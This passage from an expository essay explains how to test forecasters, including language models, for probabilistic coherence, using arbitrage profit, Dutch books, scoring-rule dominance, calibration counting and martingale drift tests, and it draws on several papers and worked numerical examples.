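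This is because logarithms measure ratios. A forecast of 0.6 for the negation implies 0.4 for the event, which isn't very different from 0.5. But a forecast of 0.01 for the negation conflicts with the 0.11 that the forecast for the event implies, which is eleven times as large. To an insurer, this can be the difference between a disaster every hundred years and one every nine. If the difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio, the linear measure is more suitable.

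The logarithmic measure also penalizes small errors in the middle of the scale less. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of only about 0.0001. Making the gap ten times smaller reduces the profit about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold in the linear program. Paleka and colleagues want this tolerance because a forecaster's answers vary a little from run to run. An election model shouldn't be discarded for giving a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next.

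The paraphrase and product rule checks have similar formulas. The algebra becomes unwieldy for most of the other checks, so a program moves the prices step by step, keeping the profit equal in every outcome, until no guaranteed profit is left. All ten checks then have the same unit, so an evaluator can add up the profits. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* used a different measure for each check, which made the scores hard to combine.

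### Is the gap larger than noise?

Paleka and colleagues also use a measure based on statistical testing, which they call the frequentist metric. They imagine a forecaster who runs a perfect simulator of the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. The forecasts would be slightly incoherent by chance if each question had its own set of runs. The standard deviation of a forecast p would be √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 runs, that is 2.5 percentage points for a 50 percent forecast but only half a point for a 1 percent forecast.

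The measure divides the observed gap by the size of the gap that chance could produce. For negation it is:

|a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a forecaster is certain. A pair of forecasts fails if the result exceeds 0.129. For a forecaster who uses 400 runs, this limit is 2.58 standard deviations, the usual cutoff for 99 percent confidence. For the logarithmic market, the pair fails if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about the profit when a forecaster's probabilities for the two parties add up to 110 percent.

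The table compares the measures on five pairs of forecasts for an event and its negation.

| Forecasts | Total | Linear program | Logarithmic market | Frequentist | Result at Paleka and colleagues' cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | Passes |
| 0.99 and 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.057 | Passes |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 | Fails |
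| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 | Fails |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.288 | Fails |

The columns use different units, so a profit of 0.01 in one paper can't be compared with 0.01 in the other. The measures can also rank pairs differently. The worst pair is 0.60 and 0.60 by the linear program, but 0.89 and 0.01 by the other two measures.

The cutoffs are conventions. Paleka and colleagues didn't estimate the figure of 400 runs, which sets how strict the test is, from the noise of any real forecaster. A forecaster who always gives two opposing events 54 percent each passes every time, although chance could hardly explain such a constant error. A failure rate therefore means little without the cutoff, and reporting the average profit as well is useful.

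### Small groups of questions or the whole set

A forecaster can pass every small check and still be open to a Dutch book. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three particular genes. Studies find each gene in 60 percent of patients. If the doctor is right, every patient has at least one gene from any pair, so the doctor gives 100 percent to each of the three statements of the form "gene 1 or gene 2 is present". Each statement passes the "or" check, because 100 percent lies between 60 percent and the upper limit.

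Yet the six probabilities can't all be right. Patients would need to have at least two of the genes on average, but three genes at 60 percent each average only 1.8. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on each gene for $1.80 in total and sell a $1 ticket on each "or" statement for $3 in total, which puts the bettor $1.20 ahead before any tickets pay out. For a patient with two genes, the gene tickets pay the bettor $2 and the "or" tickets cost the bettor $3, which leaves a profit of 20 cents. With one gene the profit is also 20 cents, and with none or all three it is $1.20. The bettor is therefore guaranteed at least 20 cents, and dividing that by the total stake of $6 gives an arbitrage profit of about 0.033. Any five of the six probabilities are coherent, so a test of five or fewer would not detect the incoherence.

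Andrews and Sarkar's linear program uses all the forecasts at once and would catch this. Andrews explains that when such a test finds no profit, no further coherence test on the same answers can find a fault. This is because some probability distribution produces all the forecasts, so they satisfy every rule that holds for all distributions, including rules nobody thought to check.

This guarantee covers only the questions asked. A forecaster who gives party A a 60 percent chance of winning is coherent on that question alone, but would become incoherent by also giving party B more than 40 percent. Adding a question can never reduce the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new bet. This makes it hard to compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions, since the one who answered more had more chances to be inconsistent.

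The arbitrage profit also doesn't measure the number of faults. Suppose a forecaster's answers about one stock allow a profit of 0.02, those about another allow 0.01, and no question links the two stocks. The profit for the whole set is 0.02, because splitting the stake between the stocks would earn less than putting it all on the first. Averaging the results of many small checks better indicates how common faults are.

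Testing everything at once soon requires too much computation. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events for one day have only four atoms, the four ranges of the return. Twenty yes-or-no questions that can resolve in any combination have over a million atoms, and forty have over a trillion. The linear program is fast relative to the number of atoms, but that number can double with each new question.

Finger explains that deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If k probabilities are coherent, there is always a short proof, because some distribution over at most k + 1 atoms produces them. The hard part is finding those atoms. When every probability is 100 percent, the task becomes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It is a standard example of a problem whose solutions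 are easy to check but may be very hard to find. Finger's algorithm starts with a few atoms and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the fit. It never has to list every atom, but each search is itself a satisfiability problem.

A market maker faces a related difficulty in keeping the prices of many linked bets correct. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved that this is #P-hard for logarithmic markets, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem. It remains #P-hard even under tight limits on what traders can bet on.

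Dragonevskiy describes a practical compromise: a series of bettors, each limited to a certain number of linked questions at a time. A bettor who can use three questions finds everything that a bettor limited to two can, and possibly more. For any fixed limit, the work grows at a manageable rate as the list of questions gets longer. Paleka and colleagues' checks are near the low end of this series, with two to four questions each. They can cover any subject with little work, but they would miss the doctor's mistake. Testing the whole set is practical when the evaluator designs the questions around a small number of atoms, as Andrews and Sarkar did.

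### Does a betting loss show a fault in belief?

Philosophers have used de Finetti's theorem to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational. This Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", is controversial. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. They might also profit, because reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. Alan Hájek calls the reversed set of bets a "Czech Book".

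People may also accept bets one at a time that they would refuse together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets but not on both, because losing both would leave them without the fare. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly argues that it isn't clear why an incoherent person who cares about the net result of all their transactions ought to make all three bets in the usual argument for adding probabilities.

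Brian Hedden objects that incoherent beliefs may not recommend the individual bets that add up to a sure loss. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, gives the example of Cináed, who is 60 percent confident that it will rain and 20 percent confident that it won't. The usual argument says that he should value a ticket that pays £100 if it rains at £60, so he should be willing to sell it for £65. But if he weights each outcome by his confidence in it, he expects 0.6 × (−£35) + 0.2 × £65 = −£8 from the sale and should refuse. Pettigrew suggests that both ways of deciding are reasonable. Cináed's beliefs would then still permit a series of choices that is certain to leave him worse off, which is enough to make them irrational.

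Other replies treat the bets as a way to expose a contradiction. On a common reading of Ramsey, an incoherent person's fault is that they value the same option differently depending on how it is described. Christensen (1996) argues that the problem is in the beliefs themselves, because they support treating a set of bets as fair when the bets can't all be fair. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts a person as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as inconsistent sentences can't all be true under any interpretation. According to the encyclopedia's entry, these replies still need assumptions about how beliefs guide choices. The entry accepts that incoherence is a defect in how someone evaluates bets, but not that it is always irrational.

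Most of these objections don't affect the use of arbitrage profit as a measurement. A language model has no money to lose, and nobody needs to place the bets. The distance formula gives the same number without any betting. A profit of 0.1 means that every coherent list of probabilities differs from the forecasts by at least 10 percentage points on at least one question. The evaluator must still treat the answers as coming from a single forecaster. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout a batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

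A more relevant objection is that incoherence can come from logical ignorance. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might reasonably give it a probability below 100 percent based on the evidence they have, even though this is incoherent because the theorem is a mathematical truth. A model may likewise fail a check because the link between the questions is hard to see. An arbitrage profit on such questions partly measures skill at logic, so a profit is a clearer sign of a problem when the link is as obvious as the one between two parties' chances in an election.

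## What does a failed check prove about error and calibration?

Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate, even if nobody bets against them. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning, the total squared error will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever party wins. Forecasts of 50 percent for each would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. So we know before the election that the second pair will have the lower error, by 0.02.

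### Some coherent list always scores better

For every incoherent list of forecasts, some coherent list "dominates" it, meaning that it has a smaller total squared error in every possible outcome. No other list dominates a coherent one. De Finetti proved this for squared error. Joyce (1998) proved that some coherent list dominates each incoherent one under any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls this the original dominance argument. It gives a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on betting.

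Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, drew on earlier work by Savage and others to prove the result for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 60 percent chance. Under squared error, they expect a penalty of 0.24 if they say 60 percent and 0.2425 if they say 65 percent, so they expect to do better by stating their belief. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome, they would expect 0.48 for saying 60 percent and 0.47 for saying 65 percent, so that rule is not proper.

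The theorem fails for that improper rule. Two forecasts of 60 percent have a total distance of 1 from the outcome whoever wins, and no other pair does better in both cases. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that condition optimal.

Predd and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two events, the first of which can't happen without the second. For example, the first could be more than an inch of rain and the second any rain at all. A forecaster who gives the first a 95 percent chance and the second a 55 percent chance is incoherent, because the first can't be more likely than the second. The table compares this forecaster's total squared error with those of two coherent alternatives, one from Predd and colleagues and the other the coherent pair closest to the original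 forecasts.

| Outcome | 95% and 55% | 60% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than an inch of rain | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Some rain, up to an inch | 1.105 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.17 | 1.125 |

Both alternatives beat the original in every row, but neither beats the other in every row. The theorem therefore shows that the forecaster could do better, but it doesn't show which coherent forecasts are right.

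### The proof for squared error

Let p be the list of forecasts and w the list of outcomes, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. The total squared error is |p − w|², the squared distance between p and w. Let q be the coherent list closest to p. A dot between two lists of differences means that we multiply them question by question and add the results.

1. Every possible w is itself coherent, because it gives probability 1 to one complete outcome. The coherent set has no dents, so the straight line from q to w lies inside it.
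2. Move a fraction t of the way from q towards w. The squared distance from p becomes |p − q|² − 2t (p − q)·(w − q) + t²|w − q|². This can't be less than |p − q|², because q is the closest coherent list. Therefore 2(p − q)·(w − q) ≤ t|w − q|² for every t between 0 and 1. Since t can be as small as we like, (p − q)·(w − q) can't be positive.
3. Expanding the squared error gives |p − w|² = |p − q|² + |q − w|² − 2(p − q)·(w − q). The last term can't reduce the total, so |p − w|² ≥ |p − q|² + |q − w|².

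Replacing p with q therefore reduces the total squared error by at least |p − q|² in every outcome. For the two parties, the reduction is at least 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

No other list guarantees a larger improvement than q. If q gave the true probabilities, moving from p to q would reduce the average error by exactly |p − q|², and no list would have a smaller average error than q. For the same reason, no list dominates a coherent one. If the coherent list gave the true probabilities, every other list would have a larger average error, so every other list must do worse in at least one outcome.

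Dragonevskiy points out that the proof also works for partial repairs. An evaluator can choose to correct violations of only some simple rules, such as negation and implication, by replacing the forecasts with the closest list that satisfies those rules. This guarantees a better Brier score even if the new list still breaks other rules. But the proof doesn't cover lists with conditional forecasts, whose coherent set is curved.

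The guaranteed profit in Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic market has a similar meaning. Andrews describes it as the improvement in score that someone could guarantee by adjusting the forecasts, where each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecasts give each of two opponents a 60 percent chance of winning, changing both to 50 percent raises the total score by 0.041 whoever wins, which equals the bettor's profit.

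A correction guaranteed to improve one score can worsen another. Suppose a forecaster gives 89 percent to an event and 1 percent to its negation. Moving to about 96.6 and 3.4 percent gives the largest guaranteed improvement in the logarithmic score. But if the event doesn't happen, this move raises the total squared error from 1.77 to 1.87. The largest guaranteed improvement in squared error comes from moving to 94 and 6 percent.

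### The provable error can be a small part of the actual error

For the forecaster who gives both parties 60 percent, the guaranteed improvement of 0.02 is less than 4 percent of the total squared error of 0.52. A better-informed forecaster who gave the winner 90 percent and the loser 10 percent would have a total error of 0.02, which is 0.50 lower. We can infer only 0.02 of that difference from the first forecaster's incoherence.

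The provable part of the error also shrinks quickly as forecasts become more coherent. If the total of two opposing forecasts differs from 100 percent by g, the guaranteed improvement is g²/2. A total of 120 percent gives 0.02, but 102 percent gives only 0.0002. A forecaster who nearly passes the negation check may still have large errors, but the check can prove very little of that error.

The size of a forecaster's provable error can be a misleading guide to its accuracy, as two forecasters from the first section's table show. Generous gave the stronger party 90 percent and the weaker one 20 percent. Moving to 85 and 15 percent would improve its Brier score from 0.165 to 0.1625. Contrary was coherent, so it had no provable error, but its Brier score was 0.52.

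### A lower limit on the largest mistake

An arbitrage profit also means that at least one forecast differs from the true probability by at least the amount of the profit. This is because the true probabilities are coherent, and every coherent set of probabilities differs from the forecasts by at least that much on at least one question.

If the forecasts for party A and party B are both 60 percent, the profit is 0.1, so at least one forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points or more. If each party has a 50 percent chance, both forecasts are 10 points too high. If party A has a 60 percent chance, its forecast is right and party B's is 20 points too high. If party A has a 95 percent chance, its forecast is 35 points too low and party B's is 55 points too high.

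This argument doesn't depend on what we mean by a "true" probability. It could be the chance an ideally informed forecaster would give, or 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. Both sets of probabilities are coherent, so the limit holds for both. We only need to use the same standard for every question and be sure that the questions are related as we assume.

Arbitrage profit doesn't set an upper limit on a forecaster's errors. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. These forecasts are coherent whatever events we ask about, so the arbitrage profit is zero, but some of the probabilities will almost certainly be wrong by 100 points.

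The profit also doesn't show which forecast to change. Moving both forecasts from 60 to 50 percent reduces the total squared error, because the loser's falls from 0.36 to 0.25 while the winner's rises by less, from 0.16 to 0.25. Someone who only needs the forecast for party A therefore can't be sure that the correction will help.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily identify the mistake. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 40 percent chance that party A will lose. This agrees with the 60 percent chance that A will win and conflicts with the 60 percent chance for B, but it doesn't prove that B's forecast is wrong, because the two forecasts about A could share the same mistake. To tell which forecasts are wrong, we need evidence about the election itself.

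### Counting can prove miscalibration

Checking calibration normally requires the answers, but sometimes we know the number of true claims in advance. If we take any set of true-or-false claims and add the negation of each one, exactly half of the resulting claims are true, even if nobody ever finds out which half.

If a forecaster is calibrated on these claims, the average forecast must be 50 percent. Among the claims given 70 percent, for example, 70 percent are true, so the average forecast in that group equals the share of true claims. The same holds for every other group, and therefore for all the claims together, half of which are true. An average forecast of 60 percent proves that the forecaster is miscalibrated on these claims and that the forecasts are 10 points too high on average.

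The same method works whenever the number of true claims is known. Exactly one of 100 cardinals will become pope, so a calibrated forecaster's probabilities for the cardinals must average 1 percent.

The average only shows whether a forecaster's probabilities tend to be too high or too low overall. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to claims that come true 70 percent of the time, and 10 percent to their negations, is overconfident, but the errors cancel out and the average is still 50 percent. Contrary passes for the same reason.

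Grouping claims by their stated probability can reveal miscalibration that the overall average misses. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to both sides of 200 questions and 30 percent to both sides of another 100. The average over all 600 claims is 50 percent, which is also the share that are true. But the 400 claims given 60 percent consist entirely of opposing pairs, so exactly half of them are true, which proves the forecaster is miscalibrated, again without knowing any answers.

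Even with this closer look, incoherence does not always prove miscalibration. Patchwork was incoherent but still calibrated. The claims it gave 60 percent included some without their negations, and enough of those came true to bring the share of true claims in the whole group to 60 percent.

### A forecaster can be calibrated and incoherent

A forecaster can also be incoherent because it uses what it knows for one wording of a question but not for another. Imagine 100 events, half of which will happen. The forecaster correctly gives 100 or 0 percent when we ask whether each event will happen, but always says 50 percent when we ask whether it will *not* happen.

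This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because all the claims given 100 percent are true, none of those given 0 percent are, and half of those given 50 percent are. But every pair of forecasts adds up to 150 or 50 percent, so the arbitrage profit on each pair is 0.25, two and a half times the profit for two forecasts of 60 percent.

Making these forecasts coherent can destroy their calibration. The closest coherent forecasts are 75 percent for every true claim and 25 percent for every false one, so the forecaster becomes underconfident. The Brier score still improves, from 0.125 to 0.0625, as the dominance theorem guarantees. It would be better to copy the answers from the first wording to the second, but we couldn't know this from the forecasts alone.

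The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) discusses attempts by van Fraassen and Shimony to derive coherence from calibration. They compare each forecast with the share of relevantly similar claims that are true. With suitable rules for what counts as similar, these shares obey the laws of probability, so forecasts that match them are coherent. For instance, if 70 percent of a group of claims are true, 30 percent of their negations are true, so a forecaster who matches both shares passes the negation check.

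This argument doesn't apply to the forecaster who knows the answers to only one wording, because the claims and their negations are grouped differently. The original claims fall into two groups, at 100 and 0 percent, but their negations form a single group at 50 percent. Ordinary calibration allows this because it groups claims only by their forecasts. The philosophers' version is more demanding, and an evaluator who used it would have to justify which claims they treat as similar.

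### Is it better to be less incoherent?

People can't make all their beliefs coherent, so philosophers have asked whether getting closer is worthwhile. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that moving forecasts straight towards the closest coherent ones guarantees better accuracy at every step, provided distance is measured in a way that matches the scoring rule. For example, suppose someone gives 60 percent to an event and 60 percent to its negation, for a total squared error of 0.52. Moving halfway to 50 and 50 percent lowers the error to 0.505, and moving all the way lowers it to 0.5.

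Even with their result, the less incoherent of two forecasters can be less accurate, as Contrary and Generous show. The distance from coherence does measure how much guaranteed accuracy a forecaster gives up, so a forecaster closer to coherence is doing better in that respect. But it isn't clear how much this matters if their forecasts are further from the truth.

Babic (2021) objects that such comparisons between incoherent people depend too much on luck. New evidence can determine by chance whether a small inconsistency becomes serious or harmless. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to snow, 10 percent to snow with a school closure, and 5 percent to snow without one. The last two should add up to 10 percent but add up to 15. If it snows and the person divides both by the 10 percent chance of snow, they get a 100 percent chance that the school closes and a 50 percent chance that it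 stays open. If it doesn't snow, these forecasts no longer matter.

A forecaster can also become coherent in a way that makes its forecasts less accurate. Generous could become coherent by giving both parties 50 percent in every election, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.165 to 0.25. *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* (2024) concludes more generally that incoherence can be the best option for people with limited abilities.

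In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, David Thorstad argues that methods which produce more accurate judgments are often more prone to incoherence. For example, one way to judge which of two cities is larger is to compare them on a series of clues, such as whether each has an airport, and stop at the first difference. Waiting until one city leads by two clues is probably more accurate, because a single misleading clue no longer decides the answer. But this method can rank city A above B, B above C, and C above A.

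Thorstad also expects people to judge better if they use different methods for different problems, although those methods may give conflicting answers. This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees that a better list of forecasts exists, because a person with limited time may have no method that reliably finds it.

### Does incoherence have practical costs?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that incoherent people end up worse off and found little (*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, 2016). They first searched for "money pumps", in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and keeps paying to swap one for another. None of the 107 articles they found showed this happening to a real person.

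They also reviewed 1,036 articles related to preference reversals, such as choosing one lottery ticket but putting a higher price on another. Only four studies tested whether people lost money as a result, and the participants soon learned to avoid most losses. In one study, the rate of reversals fell from 33 percent to below 5 percent after the experimenters had exploited the reversals for nine rounds.

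Arkes and colleagues then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples they had missed. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people placed hypothetical bets that treated "A and B" as more likely than A alone. They accept that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove there is none, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. Most of their searches were also about inconsistent choices, so they provide less evidence about incoherent probabilities.

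In their AIDS example, someone who gives a 1 percent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 99 percent chance that it doesn't is coherent. Someone who gives those claims 99.9 percent and 1 percent is incoherent but much closer to the truth, with a total squared error of about 0.0001 instead of 1.96. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view similar to the first, and one study estimated that the resulting delay in treatment caused about 330,000 deaths.

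Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared the coherence of people's beliefs about an important decision with the accuracy of those beliefs. Arkes and colleagues knew of no other study that had done this. The researchers asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The participants estimated how common the disease is, how often the test gives correct results for people with and without it, and how likely someone with a given result is to have it. Bayes' rule links these estimates, so the researchers could check whether they were consistent with each other and then compare them with the medical evidence. They found no correlation between coherence and accuracy, and the most coherent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

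This was a single survey on one medical topic, so the result may not hold for other questions or for language models. The result is also compatible with the dominance theorem, because the theorem compares a forecaster's answers with a corrected version of the same answers, while the survey compared different people. An economist who starts from a badly wrong estimate of how common the disease is can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still get the wrong answer.

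## Can changes in a forecast over time be tested before the outcome is known?

Two kinds of check can test forecasts over time before the outcome is known. A deadline check compares forecasts made on the same day for different deadlines. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2030 than by 2027. A drift check follows forecasts of the same events as new evidence arrives. A coherent forecaster may revise its forecasts often, but it can't expect them to rise or fall on average. If they keep moving in one direction, some of its assumptions are probably wrong, even if its forecasts were coherent every day.

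### Deadlines compared on the same day

Anything that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2030, so a deadline check is a kind of implication check. As the deadline moves later, the forecast must rise or stay the same.

Forecasts for two deadlines also imply a forecast for the time between them. Suppose a forecaster gives a new vaccine a 20 percent chance of approval by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2030, which leaves a 30 percent chance of approval in between. There is an 80 percent chance that 2027 ends without approval, and if it does, the forecast for 2030 should be 30/80, or 37.5 percent. An evaluator can ask for this conditional forecast today and compare the answer with the 37.5 percent implied by the other two.

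*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* includes an early test of forecasts ordered by time. The researchers wrote 50 questions about quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the values in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, then scored the order of the answers from 0 (correct) to 1 (reversed). They counted a score above 0.2 as a strong violation, which takes a badly jumbled order, since swapping the values for two neighbouring years scores 0.05. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16 percent. Both models are now old, and the questions were about quantities rather than the probability of an event by each deadline.

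The closest newer result comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on chains of nested events, with each question answered separately. Its forecast for a narrower event exceeded its forecast for the next broader one by an average of 1.9 percentage points, counting pairs in the right order as zero. Some individual violations could still be large. The chains also include other kinds of nested events, so the result is only indirect evidence about deadlines.

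### Why a coherent forecaster expects no change

Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecaster's possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. In the vaccine example, the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that the vaccine will be approved by the end of 2027, which would raise its forecast to 100 percent. If the vaccine hasn't been approved by then, it expects its forecast to be 37.5 percent on average. The weighted average is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 37.5 = 50 percent, which is today's forecast.

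The forecast for 2030 will therefore probably fall, but a small chance of a large rise balances this. A steady decline in one forecast isn't evidence of a mistake, since it may only mean that less time is left for the event to happen.

The martingale property follows from the law of total probability, with the possible pieces of evidence as the conditions, provided the forecaster adopts its conditional forecasts when the evidence arrives. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related rule, the reflection principle. Your probability for an event today, given that you will assign it probability x tomorrow, should be x. So if you are certain that you will say 80 percent tomorrow, you should say 80 percent now.

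A forecaster who plans to break its own conditional forecasts is open to a Dutch book. David Lewis devised the argument, which works like this:

1. A forecaster gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of leading next week's poll, and a 60 percent chance of winning the election if they lead. However, it plans to raise the chance of winning to 80 percent if they do lead.
2. Today, a bettor pays the forecaster 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins. The forecaster will refund the price if the candidate doesn't lead the poll.
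3. The bettor also sells the forecaster a ticket that pays 20 cents if the candidate leads the poll, for 10 cents.
4. If the candidate leads, the bettor sells the forecaster a $1 ticket on the candidate winning, now for 80 cents. The two election tickets cancel out and leave the bettor 20 cents ahead. The bettor pays out 20 cents on the poll ticket but keeps its price, for a total profit of 10 cents.
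5. If the candidate doesn't lead, the bettor refunds nothing, gets the 60 cents back and keeps the 10 cents from the poll ticket.

The bettor can do this only by knowing the plan in advance. If the forecaster revises its forecast for a reason it didn't foresee, such as finding an arithmetic error or thinking of a possibility it had overlooked, no one could have arranged the bets. The news may also contain more than the condition mentioned, for instance that the candidate leads the poll by 15 points. A difference between a conditional forecast and the later forecast is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove a mistake.

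The reflection principle also fails when people have reason to distrust their later opinions. If you expect that after several drinks you will feel sure you can drive safely, you shouldn't feel sure of it now. Forgetting is another exception, since you shouldn't become less certain of what you had for lunch today because you expect to have forgotten it in a year.

### How much movement is too much?

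The martingale property also limits how much a forecast should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that a coherent forecast's expected movement should equal the expected reduction in its uncertainty. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent.

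Let p be today's forecast and p′ the next one. The difference between the movement and the fall in uncertainty is:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

We can check this by multiplying out both sides. The forecaster knows p today and expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right side has an expected value of zero. Therefore:

expected (p′ − p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The same holds for any number of steps, because we can add the steps together. If the forecast eventually reaches 0 or 100 percent, the expected total movement equals the uncertainty at the start.

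Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25 percent, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50 percent and then moves to either 0 or 100 percent, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Each case has a 50 percent chance, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

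A single forecast can move enough to look suspicious before its question resolves. According to Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper, a coherent forecaster who starts at 50 percent should expect less than a 5 percent chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) above 2.69. A forecast that keeps swinging between 30 and 70 percent would exceed this after about 17 swings. There is no similar test for too little movement in a single forecast. If a politician will lose after any gaffe, a coherent forecast of their chance of winning can rise slightly each day without one, and its total movement may stay close to zero.

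The working paper also applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified, or 32 percent more excluding the final jump to the known outcome. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to have this problem in the second half, so it seems to be a lasting habit.

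Random variation in answers also creates excess movement. If a language model's answers vary around its usual forecast with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this variation adds about 0.005 to the squared movement per update on average, as much as a real change of 7 points. An evaluator should therefore average several answers at each date before concluding that a model overreacts to news.

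### How evidence can expose a coherent forecaster

The martingale property concerns the changes that the forecaster itself expects. If the forecaster's assumptions are wrong, the actual evidence may push its forecasts in one direction, even though it updates correctly every time.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many new bridges a 10 percent chance of needing replacement by 2050. Inspectors then examine every bridge, and their verdict is right 80 percent of the time, both for bridges that will need replacement and for those that won't. Out of 100 bridges, the forecaster expects:

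- 26 warnings, 8 of them correct, so a warning should raise the forecast to 8/26, or 31 percent
- 74 clean reports, 2 of them wrong, so a clean report should lower the forecast to 2/74, or 2.7 percent

The average of these forecasts, weighted by 26 and 74, is 10 percent. The expected squared movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both about 0.015, as the identity requires.

Now suppose half the bridges will actually need replacement. The inspectors will give about 50 warnings instead of 26, and the average forecast will rise to about 17 percent. This upward drift is visible right after the inspections, decades before anyone can score the forecasts. The average squared movement also no longer matches the average fall in uncertainty, because movement is 0.024 while uncertainty rises by 0.030.

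No bettor could have guaranteed a profit against this forecaster, because its forecasts before the inspections were coherent and it applied Bayes' rule correctly afterwards. The drift is evidence against its 10 percent prior, because so many warnings would be very unlikely under that prior.

The size of the drift depends on both the error in the prior and the strength of the evidence:

average drift = (true share − prior) × (average later forecast for true claims − average later forecast for false claims)

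This is because the average later forecast is a mixture of the averages for true and false claims, and it would equal the prior if the prior were right. For the bridges, the later forecasts average 25.2 percent for those that will need replacement and 8.3 percent for the others. These averages differ by 16.8 points (not 16.9, because of rounding), so the drift is 0.4 × 16.8, or 6.7 percentage points.

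The test works only if the evidence is informative. If inspectors guessed at random, every forecast would stay at 10 percent however many bridges needed replacement. If they were right 55 percent of the time, the drift would be only about 0.14 percentage points. The expected drift would reach three standard errors with about 30 bridges for the better inspectors, but would take about 1,400 for the worse ones. These bridge counts hold only if the verdicts are independent. Thirty forecasts that all react to the same election poll are closer to one test than to thirty.

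Changes in a forecast over time provide little evidence on many of the questions that most need coherence checks. Nobody can directly observe the result of an action that was never taken, and a forecast about 2100 may have no useful early signs. A forecaster who ignores all news also shows no drift, so a lack of drift is reassuring only if the evaluator knows that relevant evidence arrived.

The drift shows that the forecaster's assumptions don't fit the evidence, but the evaluator can't attribute it to a wrong prior without separately knowing how reliable the inspectors' warnings are. There would be just as many warnings if only 10 percent of the bridges needed replacement but inspectors wrongly warned about 47 percent of the others.

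Errors in opposite directions can cancel out here too, so an evaluator should also measure drift separately for forecasts that started low and those that started high.

Tests of drift and tests of movement are good at detecting different faults. In their working paper, Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received a long series of signals, each right 75 percent of the time. The correct starting forecast was 50 percent. The table shows how often each test detected a fault in a sample of 100 forecasts followed over time.

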